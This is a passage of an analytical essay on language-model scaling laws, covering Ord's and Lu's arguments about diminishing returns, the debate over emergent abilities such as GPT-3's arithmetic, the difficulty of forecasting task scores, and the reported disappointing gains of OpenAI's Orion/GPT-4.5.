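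At Chinchilla's compute, the 2022 formula predicts less improvement than the 2020 formula, despite its larger exponent. It gives a loss of 1.92 to 1.97, depending on the constants, compared with about 1.71. The comparison is rough because the teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently. The two formulas nearly agree at around 10^20 FLOP, a scale that the 2020 experiments covered. In the 2022 formula, about a third of the loss at that scale is reducible, so an exponent of 0.155 on the reducible part acts like an exponent of about 0.05 on the total loss. As the reducible share shrinks, so does the apparent exponent, which is below 0.02 at Chinchilla's scale.

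Kaplan and colleagues gave a reason to prefer measuring loss by its distance from the floor. Adding random tokens to every test passage would raise every model's loss by the same amount, since no model can predict them, but the models would be just as capable as before. Percentage changes in the whole loss therefore depend partly on how much noise the text contains. Distance from the floor avoids this problem, and the team suggested that even a small reduction in it might represent a significant gain in quality.

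Researchers cannot observe the floor, so they infer it from how the curve bends. The estimates in the first table run from 1.69 to 1.89. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants leave a reducible loss of 0.23 and Epoch's leave 0.16. A claim that a model has closed half of the remaining gap therefore depends heavily on which estimate of the floor it uses.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord made the pessimistic case in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay released by the research organisation Forethought. He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so under the 2020 law compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and data as the 11th. Computer scientists often treat a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as some power of its size, but that power is rarely higher than 3. Ord called the 2020 law "a pretty bad scaling relationship" in an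 interview with 80,000 Hours.

Ord thinks the charts in the 2020 paper made the relation look better than it was. Both axes were logarithmic, and the plotting software cropped each chart so that its line ran from corner to corner, which made the line's apparent steepness meaningless. On one chart, the loss fell from 6 to 3 while compute rose a millionfold.

He was impressed by how quickly companies increased compute. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Capabilities improved quickly over time but poorly per unit of compute. The laws were valuable because they made the poor returns predictable, so a company could plan around them.

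He thinks better algorithms do not fix this relation. He cites Epoch estimates that each year training compute grew about fourfold, while algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three. If the loss is k·C^−0.05, a better algorithm lowers k but does not change the exponent. Computer scientists do not consider a problem solved when someone makes an exponentially slow method for it three times faster.

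Ord notes that the 2022 curve of loss against compute bends on logarithmic axes, and concludes that returns are even worse than a power law. He is right about the whole loss, but the floor alone is enough to produce such a bend. In the same formula, the loss above the floor follows a power law with an exponent three times as large as the one he criticises. Measuring loss this way weakens his conclusion but doesn't overturn it, because an exponent of 0.15 to 0.2 still means steeply diminishing returns.

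#### Room to spend

One explanation, from Ord, is that developers liked the scaling laws because training runs were still cheap compared with what a large company could pay and with what a system able to do much of the world's work would be worth. With spending still so low, scaling up could be a good investment despite the poor returns.

If training compute grows fourfold a year, it takes ten years to reach the million-fold increase that the 2020 law requires to halve the whole loss. Under the 2022 law with Epoch's constants, the same growth halves the reducible loss about every 2.8 years, or about every 1.6 years if algorithms also improve threefold a year. A developer whose compute grew this fast would see steady progress for as long as the growth lasted.

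The growth can't last forever, because power, chips and money will run out. In the interview, Ord guessed that after two more halvings of the error, each taking a million times more compute, "probably it's game over". Being able to spend more also does little to answer the objection to an intelligence explosion, because the money comes from outside the self-improvement loop.

Developers could run short of data before money. The formula assumes that all the training text is new, and by Epoch's constants each halving of the reducible loss takes about 6.7 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, more than 150 times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. With just 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model could remove only about half of the reducible loss. Text would then be an input that improves too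 slowly, as in Hanson's bottleneck.

#### Value may rise faster than loss falls

Loss is an average per token, and small gains per token multiply over a long text. In the table above, 49 times the compute lowers the average loss by 0.078, which raises the typical probability of each token by about 8%. The probability of a 100-token passage therefore rises by a factor of 1.08 to the 100th power, or more than 2,000. This factor doesn't measure practical value, because models are rarely used to reproduce passages word for word, but it shows that a small drop in average loss can reflect a large change in the model's predictions.

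Ord says that financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality, perhaps even more than in proportion to compute, but he gives no data on the size of the effect. Kaplan and colleagues said that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss leads to better performance on useful tasks. GPT-3's sudden competence at arithmetic later became the best-known example of an ability that the smooth loss curve did not show.

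For an AI that does research, the relevant value is research output. If output rose in proportion to effective compute, it would rise as about the 5.6th power of 1 divided by the reducible loss. Like Ord's 20th power, this extreme-sounding exponent comes from the choice to measure quality by loss, and neither exponent measures how much more a better model can discover.

#### Can the exponent change?

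Ord treats algorithmic progress as a series of reductions in the constant. The step from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's is a partial counterexample. If the 2022 formula is right and a developer follows the 2020 advice, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27. The shortage of text eventually accounts for most of the reducible loss, which then falls as C^−0.10 instead of C^−0.18. Halving it takes about 1,100 times the compute instead of 49 times. Dividing the same compute as Chinchilla recommends therefore improves the exponent, and the benefit grows with scale.

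At Gopher's scale, the benefit was still modest. By Epoch's constants, a model with the best split would have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Correcting a bad split is also a one-time gain, after which the exponent stays at αβ/(α+β) unless someone finds a way to raise α or β.

Hoffmann and colleagues noted that both exponents, α and β, were below 0.5, a value that mathematical theory suggests for simpler cases of each term. They wrote that future methods should aim to increase the exponents. If both reached 0.5, halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute instead of 49 times. The theory covers two-layer networks and standard optimisation methods, so it does not guarantee that a large language model can reach 0.5.

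Some evidence suggests that algorithmic gains do more than lower the constant. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. A change in the constant alone would help every model by the same factor, so their estimate would fit a slowly improving exponent, but it could also mean that developers tuned their methods for large models. Ord expects that better-scaling methods exist, because people achieve general intelligence without reading the entire internet. He thinks discovering one could produce a sudden jump in capability, since the industry already has enormous data centres ready to use it.

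### Lu's efficiency doublings

Ord's comparison with computer science also assumes that the constant improves a limited number of times. If the constant keeps improving by the same factor every year, the improvement grows exponentially and can offset the diminishing returns along the curve.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, makes this explicit. Lu separates the "logical compute" in a scaling law, the amount of work the model's calculations imply, from the energy it takes to perform them. Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, new architectures and better software all increase the logical compute per joule. If efficiency doubles g times a year and the developer uses the same amount of energy every year, then after t years the total logical compute has grown by a factor of

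1 + (2^(g·t) − 1)/(g·ln 2)

and the reducible loss has fallen to that factor raised to the power −κ, where κ is the compute exponent, αβ/(α+β).

Lu's chart sets κ at 0.063 without explaining the choice, although the paper derives κ from the 2022 formula, where the fitted constants give 0.15 to 0.2. With 0.063, one halving of the reducible loss takes about 60,000 times the compute. With Epoch's exponent of 0.178, Lu's equation gives these times:

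| Efficiency gain | First halving of reducible loss | Second halving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 years | 2,330 more years |
| Doubling every two years | 8.3 years | 11.1 more years |
| Doubling every 16 months | 6.3 years | 7.4 more years |

Without efficiency gains, each halving of the reducible loss eventually takes 49 times as long as the last. If efficiency doubles regularly, the time between halvings settles at a constant, so the reducible loss falls exponentially over time even though each halving still takes 49 times the compute.

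The 16-month figure comes from a study of how quickly image-recognition algorithms improved between 2012 and 2019. Lu also cites a 280-fold fall, over about two years, in the cost of running a model at a fixed test score, which would mean about four doublings a year. That figure is a price for running models, so it does not measure training efficiency.

The paper's title overstates its result. Efficiency doublings are necessary for continued scaling only if spending stays flat, and companies have been increasing training compute fourfold a year. For a decade or so, they can scale by buying more compute. Lu's claim is stronger over the longer run, because no budget can grow 49-fold for every halving indefinitely.

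Lu treats the rate of doubling as an external input. In a self-improving system, AI would do some of the research that produces the doublings, and the rate could rise or fall. The equation can't be used to predict which, because it has no term for researchers.

### The old objection and the measured curve

The scaling laws have the form that the sceptic of 2010 settled on, in which each doubling of resources brings a fixed proportional gain. Each doubling of compute cuts the loss by 3.4% under the 2020 law, and cuts the reducible loss by about 12% under the 2022 law with Epoch's constants. The sceptics were right that raw computing power brings steeply diminishing returns, at least as measured by loss.

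Yudkowsky's 2008 guess of an exponent of 0.25 was a little more optimistic. If effectiveness is 1 divided by the reducible loss, the measured exponent of 0.178 means that ten thousand times the compute makes an AI about five times as effective, where he had supposed ten. (An exponent of 0.25 is also what the 2022 formula would give if α and β both reached 0.5.)

If the whole loop consisted of an AI improving its own efficiency on a fixed stock of chips, progress would fizzle, as the sceptics predicted. Assume that the AI's research speed is proportional to 1 divided by its reducible loss, and that each equal amount of research adds the same amount of effective compute. The exponent a in the growth equation is then 0.178, and each doubling of effective compute takes about 1.8 times as long as the last.

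But if research speed is proportional to the inverse sixth power of the reducible loss, the exponent becomes 6 × 0.178 = 1.07, and progress accelerates. The scaling law is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether progress accelerates.

An efficiency gain can also strengthen the feedback loop between AI and AI research without lowering a model's loss. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so the same chips could run several times as many copies. In Jones's model with AI researchers, the full increase in copies adds to research effort, however small the scaling exponent is, although duplicated work and a shortage of chips for experiments may limit the benefit.

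The sceptics' other claim was that new ideas become harder to find. A scaling law keeps the method fixed and varies the compute, so it can't be used to predict how many improvements to the method remain or how much research the next one will take. Finding the Chinchilla recipe, one such improvement, took more than 400 training runs, all on models much smaller than the one they helped to design.

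## GPT-3's arithmetic and the dispute over sudden abilities

The smooth loss curves gave no warning of what happened when OpenAI tested GPT-3 on arithmetic.

### The jump between 13 and 175 billion parameters

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports tests of every size on 2,000 randomly generated problems for each kind of arithmetic task. The prompt included solved examples, a method called few-shot prompting. An answer counted only if it was exactly right.

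| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |

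The largest model had not simply memorised the answers. The researchers found 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in its training data, and two of the subtraction problems. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. Without the solved examples, the model got only 34% of three-digit additions right, according to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

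Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The score stays near chance as models grow and then rises well above it. On one of their arithmetic tests, which combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute.

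"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" puts the start of the rise at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Most of the rise came later, since the 13-billion model still got under 10% on all these tasks in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so its results leave open whether the improvement was gradual or abrupt across that 13-fold gap in compute.

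Wei and colleagues measured loss on six tasks with emergent scores from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Loss was already falling at model sizes where the scores stayed near chance, and it did not jump as the scores did.

MMLU scores can rise sharply while average loss falls only slightly. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than the 25% expected from guessing on its four-option exam questions. Chinchilla, trained with about 60 times the compute, scored 67.6%. Over that range, the 2022 formula with Epoch's constants gives a drop in average loss of about 8%, from about 2.14 to 1.97.

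### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose the loss per token on a task, ℓ, falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−ℓ). If mistakes are independent, the probability of getting ten tokens right in a row is e^(−10ℓ).

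| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens in ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as the models get larger, but a plot of only the last column shows them going from unable to do the task to usually able within a few sizes.

A small test makes the jump look sharper. On 2,000 problems, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would get about two answers right. A model at 0.4 would get about one in 10,000 right, so it would probably score zero, and any improvement up to that point would not appear on the chart. Testing only a few large models also makes a rise look sudden.

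Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an answer into the correct one, and found that performance improved smoothly with model size. With exact match and many more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

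The formula is only an approximation. If GPT-3 had been equally accurate on every digit, its 80% accuracy on three-digit addition would imply about 75% on four-digit addition, but it scored 26%. Although tokens don't correspond exactly to digits, the gap is large enough to suggest that longer sums are also harder per digit.

Outside researchers could not test most of the models with reported jumps, so the team used published BIG-Bench results. Of the benchmark's 39 measures, at most five showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei compiled by hand appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The strength of this evidence depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two measures, because common measures would account for most of the jumps even if the choice of measure had no effect.

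The team also created an apparent jump by changing how they measured performance. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

Some jumps could also be due to chance. The paper counts at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about ten model families in BIG-Bench. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, although those figures multiply to about 88,000. Either number is large enough for random variation to produce some curves that look emergent.

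Schaeffer and colleagues claim less than their paper's title suggests. They say that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models may have others that are truly emergent.

### Jumps under smoother scores

One reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A calculator that gets 95% of its digits right is a bad calculator, and a program with one wrong line may not run. For these uses, the last column of the table measures what the user cares about, and the rise from 0.1% to 60% is real. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on human preferences, so their argument is mainly about prediction. An exact-match score can stay at zero while a smoother measure of the same outputs improves, which makes the later rise easier to predict.

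Another reply is that some jumps remain under smoother scores. Wei and colleagues had already considered exact-match scoring as an explanation but thought it incomplete, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is not a long string of tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues responded that multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing. A model gets full credit for giving the correct option the highest probability, so a shift from 24% to 26% can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

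Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by looking directly at the probabilities. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave 12 sets of questions to versions saved throughout training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

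For MMLU and C-Eval, the team also plotted the probability the model gave to the correct option, a measure with no cut-off, and found the same threshold.

A third measure, the Brier score, seemed to give a different result. It adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that puts all its confidence in one random option out of four averages 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. In Du and colleagues' tests, the Brier score fell before the loss reached 2.2, but it was no better than 0.75 until the threshold. This casts some doubt on one of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, in which jumps by LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared when measured by Brier score. Part of that smooth improvement could have come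 from the models spreading probability more evenly across the options.

The evidence from Du and colleagues is narrower than their conclusion that continuous measures cannot remove the tipping points. They applied those measures to two exam sets but not to the word problems, where the scoring argument is most plausible because the answers require a long chain of reasoning. Scores also climbed gradually once they exceeded chance, so the curve bends rather than jumping. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their method of dividing it into tokens.

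#### Arithmetic improved faster than loss

The scoring argument does not explain why the underlying accuracy on arithmetic rose so quickly. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80% with 13 times the compute. If we treat each score as the probability of the right answer, the loss on the whole answer, −ln(p), fell from at least 2.3 to 0.22, a factor of ten or more. By the 2022 formula with Epoch's constants, the reducible part of the average loss fell by a factor of only about 1.5 between the two sizes. If the loss on addition had fallen by the same factor, a score of 10% would have risen to a little over 20%. This calculation is rough, because a model that always picks the most likely token can score higher than its probabilities suggest, but the difference is large.

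Arithmetic may therefore have improved smoothly but still far faster than average loss did. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every jump they examined, the small exponents of the scaling laws do not apply to individual abilities.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way for a smooth loss curve to contain many abrupt changes. They suppose that predicting text depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently used ones first because those reduce the loss most. The chance that predicting a random piece of text requires the k-th most frequently used quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

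Suppose each piece of text needs one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on that text by a fixed amount G. A network that knows the first n quanta then has a loss of

L = E + G × (share of text that needs a quantum beyond the n-th)

where E is the floor. The share is the sum of all the remaining terms of the power law, which is approximately proportional to n^−α. Therefore

L − E ∝ n^−α

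If α is 0.4, about 31% of the removable loss remains after the network learns ten quanta, 13% after a hundred and 5% after a thousand. Learning the hundredth quantum removes about 0.05% of the total, which is too little to notice on a chart of average loss, even though the network goes from failure to success on the text that needs that quantum.

Michaud and colleagues derive a scaling law for parameters by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A network with twice the parameters then learns twice as many quanta, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α, where N is the number of parameters. For data, they assume that a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a quantum. Rarer quanta need more text to supply those examples, so with D training tokens the number of quanta learned grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^−(α/(α+1)).

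This gives a prediction that we can check against the fitted laws, because the exponent for parameters determines the exponent for data.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Fitted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.366 |

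The prediction is close for the published 2022 constants and poor for the other two sets. In the model, the data exponent is always the smaller of the two exponents, but it is the larger one in two of the three fits.

Michaud and colleagues first tried the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. As the training data or the network grew, the average loss fell as a power law, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. This shows that the mechanism can work on a problem built to have the required structure.

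The results for real language models were less clear-cut. The team measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for models from Pythia, an open family trained on the same text, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Some tokens went from hard to easy to predict at one particular model size. More often the loss improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if most tokens draw on several quanta.

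They also tried to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters mattered for predicting them. In one group, the tokens continued a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the scaling of the loss. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

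They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, or quanta. They also concede that a smooth process might explain the data more simply, and that some skills may depend on others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their model and suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. In either version, average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills improve at very different times.

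### Predicting scores before training

Developers could forecast what a larger model would do from its predicted loss if all jumps were scoring artefacts, but not if each skill had its own unpredictable jump. Tests have found that loss predicts scores only partly.

Performance is more predictable when averaged over many tasks. As Du and colleagues note, an earlier study by Gadre and others fitted a power law to the error rate averaged over a wide range of language tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 individual tasks in that study. On 18 of them (39%), scores followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to fit, showed no trend, or jumped. So most of the unpredictability isn't emergence in Wei's sense, and forecasters have to allow for models that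 get worse at a task as they grow.

The relation also changed with the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of common-sense sentence completion, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better at the same loss. On a test of conversational questions, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

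Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Three, including MMLU, showed clearly different trends in the two studies. On a set of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other. One group had used fewer answer choices. The trend for yes-or-no questions seemed to vanish in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. These results come from two existing sets of models, which may share biases. Lourie and colleagues think better measurement methods could make forecasts more reliable.

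Other work has had more success with a narrower problem. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts scores from training compute and the amount of context in the prompt. The researchers fitted their formula to versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, that could read longer prompts. They found that it also held for models they had left out of the fit, over three orders of magnitude in training compute. This is good evidence that some task scores can be extrapolated, but it doesn't give developers a way to identify those tasks in advance.

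Researchers have also tried predicting scores from the probability of the correct answer, in line with the scoring argument, and from more complicated formulas with breaks in them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) surveys these attempts, concludes that reliable prediction "remains a challenge", and abandons fixed formulas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the sudden appearance of abilities as contested.

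#### Moving thresholds

Even a correct forecast of the size at which an ability appears can go out of date. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and a LaMDA model with 137 billion scored near chance, while PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with only 62 billion. They suggest that better training data and changes in design explain the difference. Du and colleagues cite LLaMA-13B, which outperformed GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

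The same has happened with arithmetic. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got at least 98.5% of simple additions and subtractions right. The problems differed from OpenAI's, and a small modern model may have been trained on far more text than GPT-3, so the comparison covers only model size.

The score can also change after training. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested GPT-5 on multiplication, requiring the first 15 significant digits to be correct. GPT-5 scored 14.2% at its lowest reasoning setting and 97.8% at its highest.

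### What jumps do to the objection

GPT-3's arithmetic shows that returns on a task can increase rapidly while returns in loss diminish steeply. Under exact-match scoring, a small gain in per-token accuracy barely raises the score at first but raises it a great deal later.

The increasing returns on any one task must end, because no score can exceed 100%. Once a model can add reliably, more compute does not improve its addition. A jump would therefore raise the exponent *a* only temporarily. To sustain an explosion, AI systems would have to keep gaining new abilities that matter for research as old ones reached their limit.

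The quantization model gives a rough idea of how fast that might happen. Learning n quanta takes parameters proportional to n and data proportional to n^(α+1). Training compute, C, is proportional to the product of the two, so the number of quanta learned grows as C^(1/(α+2)). The exponent is about 0.48 if α is 0.083, the value for Pythia, and about 0.43 if α is 0.348, Epoch's value.

Ten times the compute then gives about three times as many skills, but cuts the removable loss by only 9% to 29%. Returns in skills still diminish, but far less steeply than returns in loss. Doubling the number of skills takes four or five times the compute, while halving the removable loss takes at least a hundred times.

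The later skills come up less often in text, but frequency is a poor measure of a skill's value. A method of proof that comes up once in a billion words barely affects the loss but could matter a great deal to a researcher. Many other rare quanta are probably trivia. Nobody has measured which kind is more common, and none of these experiments tested the ability to do AI research.

Sudden abilities don't guarantee an explosion either. Wei and colleagues point out that some abilities may never appear and others may appear and then level off. Du and colleagues say that nothing guarantees new tipping points at larger scales.

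Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers might forecast a skill by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. That would require knowing which quanta a task needs, and their method for finding quanta has been applied only to the smallest Pythia model. For tasks with long answers, a per-token score can give warning that an exact-match score is about to rise. METR's measurements of the length of task a model can complete raise a similar problem for whole jobs.

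One test in Wei and colleagues' collection, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows that extrapolating from smaller models can be badly wrong. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault. Chinchilla also failed. Google then scaled PaLM to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it scored above chance without the design change that OpenAI's team had proposed.

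## GPT-4.5 and the claim that scaling had stopped working

Results like PaLM's success on a task that smaller models had failed at encouraged developers to keep paying for larger pretraining runs. In November 2024, news reports suggested that OpenAI's latest such run had produced smaller gains than the company had hoped for.

### The Orion reports

The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's basic GPT models were improving more slowly and that the company was developing new techniques to compensate. Bloomberg, in an article that NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, reported that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training in September for a model called Orion. Two people familiar with the matter said Orion had missed the company's targets and did badly on coding questions it had not seen in training, partly because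 OpenAI had too little code to train it on. They did not consider it as big a step up from OpenAI's existing models as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5.

Bloomberg's sources described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. They said Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but by less than it should have been given its size and cost.

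All of this came from anonymous sources, and OpenAI declined to comment. Orion was also unfinished and still in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers adjust a model with human feedback, reinforcement learning and other methods. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Orion model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI had trained Orion partly on text generated by its own earlier models, and one employee worried that Orion might resemble them.

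### GPT-4.5's scores, price and withdrawal

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as the company's largest model and a step forward in scaling up pretraining, but gives no figures for its parameters, training text or compute. The system card, a safety report published with the release, says that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x" (OpenAI, 2025). Read literally, that describes efficiency rather than the amount of compute.

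Fortune (2025) cited outside estimates that GPT-4.5 has 4 or 5 trillion parameters, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. A LessWrong forum post, *How to Update If Pre-Training Is Dead*, put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at 100 to 200 times that of two open models trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, which implies 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its standard chat model, and with o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering.

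| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
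| MMMU (questions about images) | 74.4% | 69.1% | no score |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It scored below the reasoning model o3-mini on science, mathematics and SWE-bench, but did much better on factual knowledge. The system card described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" and reported that it scored below o3-mini and o1, another reasoning model, on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities.

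Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o is a poor way to measure what scale alone achieved. GPT-4o came out more than a year after GPT-4 and benefited from better training methods, so it was already a strong model for its size. The comparison therefore leaves out the part of GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 that GPT-4o had already achieved through those methods.

GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists it at $75 per million input tokens, against $2 for GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3. On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after the release, OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 14 July as the shutdown date. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch, in *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5*, that GPT-4.1 performed as well or better in key areas at a much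 lower cost. Subscribers could still use GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT. The withdrawal is good evidence that GPT-4.5 cost too much to serve for what it offered developers, but weak evidence about whether the pretraining run had worked.

### Diminishing returns and falling below the curve

Scaling laws predict diminishing returns, so a small gain may be what they imply. But the coverage often treated the disappointing gains as a failure of the scaling laws. The subtitle of *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter article on the November reports, described companies rethinking their strategy "as scaling laws break down".

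The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this distinction at the time. The economist Scott Sumner had argued in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* that reading a hundred more economics textbooks would not teach someone ten times as much as the first ten good ones had, and he took the Orion reports as support. Gwern replied in the comments that AI researchers had already measured those diminishing returns and used them to plan their models, and that what mattered was whether something had gone wrong beyond the diminishing returns that the power law predicted. Gwern argues in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that the phrase properly means results worse than the known power laws would give.

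*Scaling AI*, a study from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, estimated how often AI-written programs would pass their tests as the training budget grew. It shows how strong the case for slowing returns can be even without a break in the curve.

| Computing budget | Programs that pass | Programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | 35% |
| $100 million | 75% | 25% |
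| $1 billion | 80% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 10% |

Above $100 million, each tenfold increase in spending removes about a fifth of the remaining failures, so cutting the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes a thousand times the money. CSET saw early signs that these diminishing returns were weakening the drive to build ever-larger models. But it noted that record pass rates already exceeded its projections, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

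If GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a common outside estimate, and GPT-4.5 used ten times as much, the 2022 scaling law gives a rough prediction of the improvement. With Epoch's constants, the reducible loss falls by about a third, from 0.081 to 0.053, but the total loss falls by only 1.5%, from 1.898 to 1.870. If the run had achieved only half the predicted gain, its loss would have been 1.884. That would be a serious failure of the scaling law, but the difference is less than 1% of the total loss, and nobody could detect it from a product's test scores.

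By the same formula, the seventyfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was enough to cut the reducible loss by about 53%. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but a tenfold step should produce a smaller improvement than a seventyfold one. Bloomberg's comparison with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is fairer, because OpenAI treats half a version number as roughly a tenfold step.

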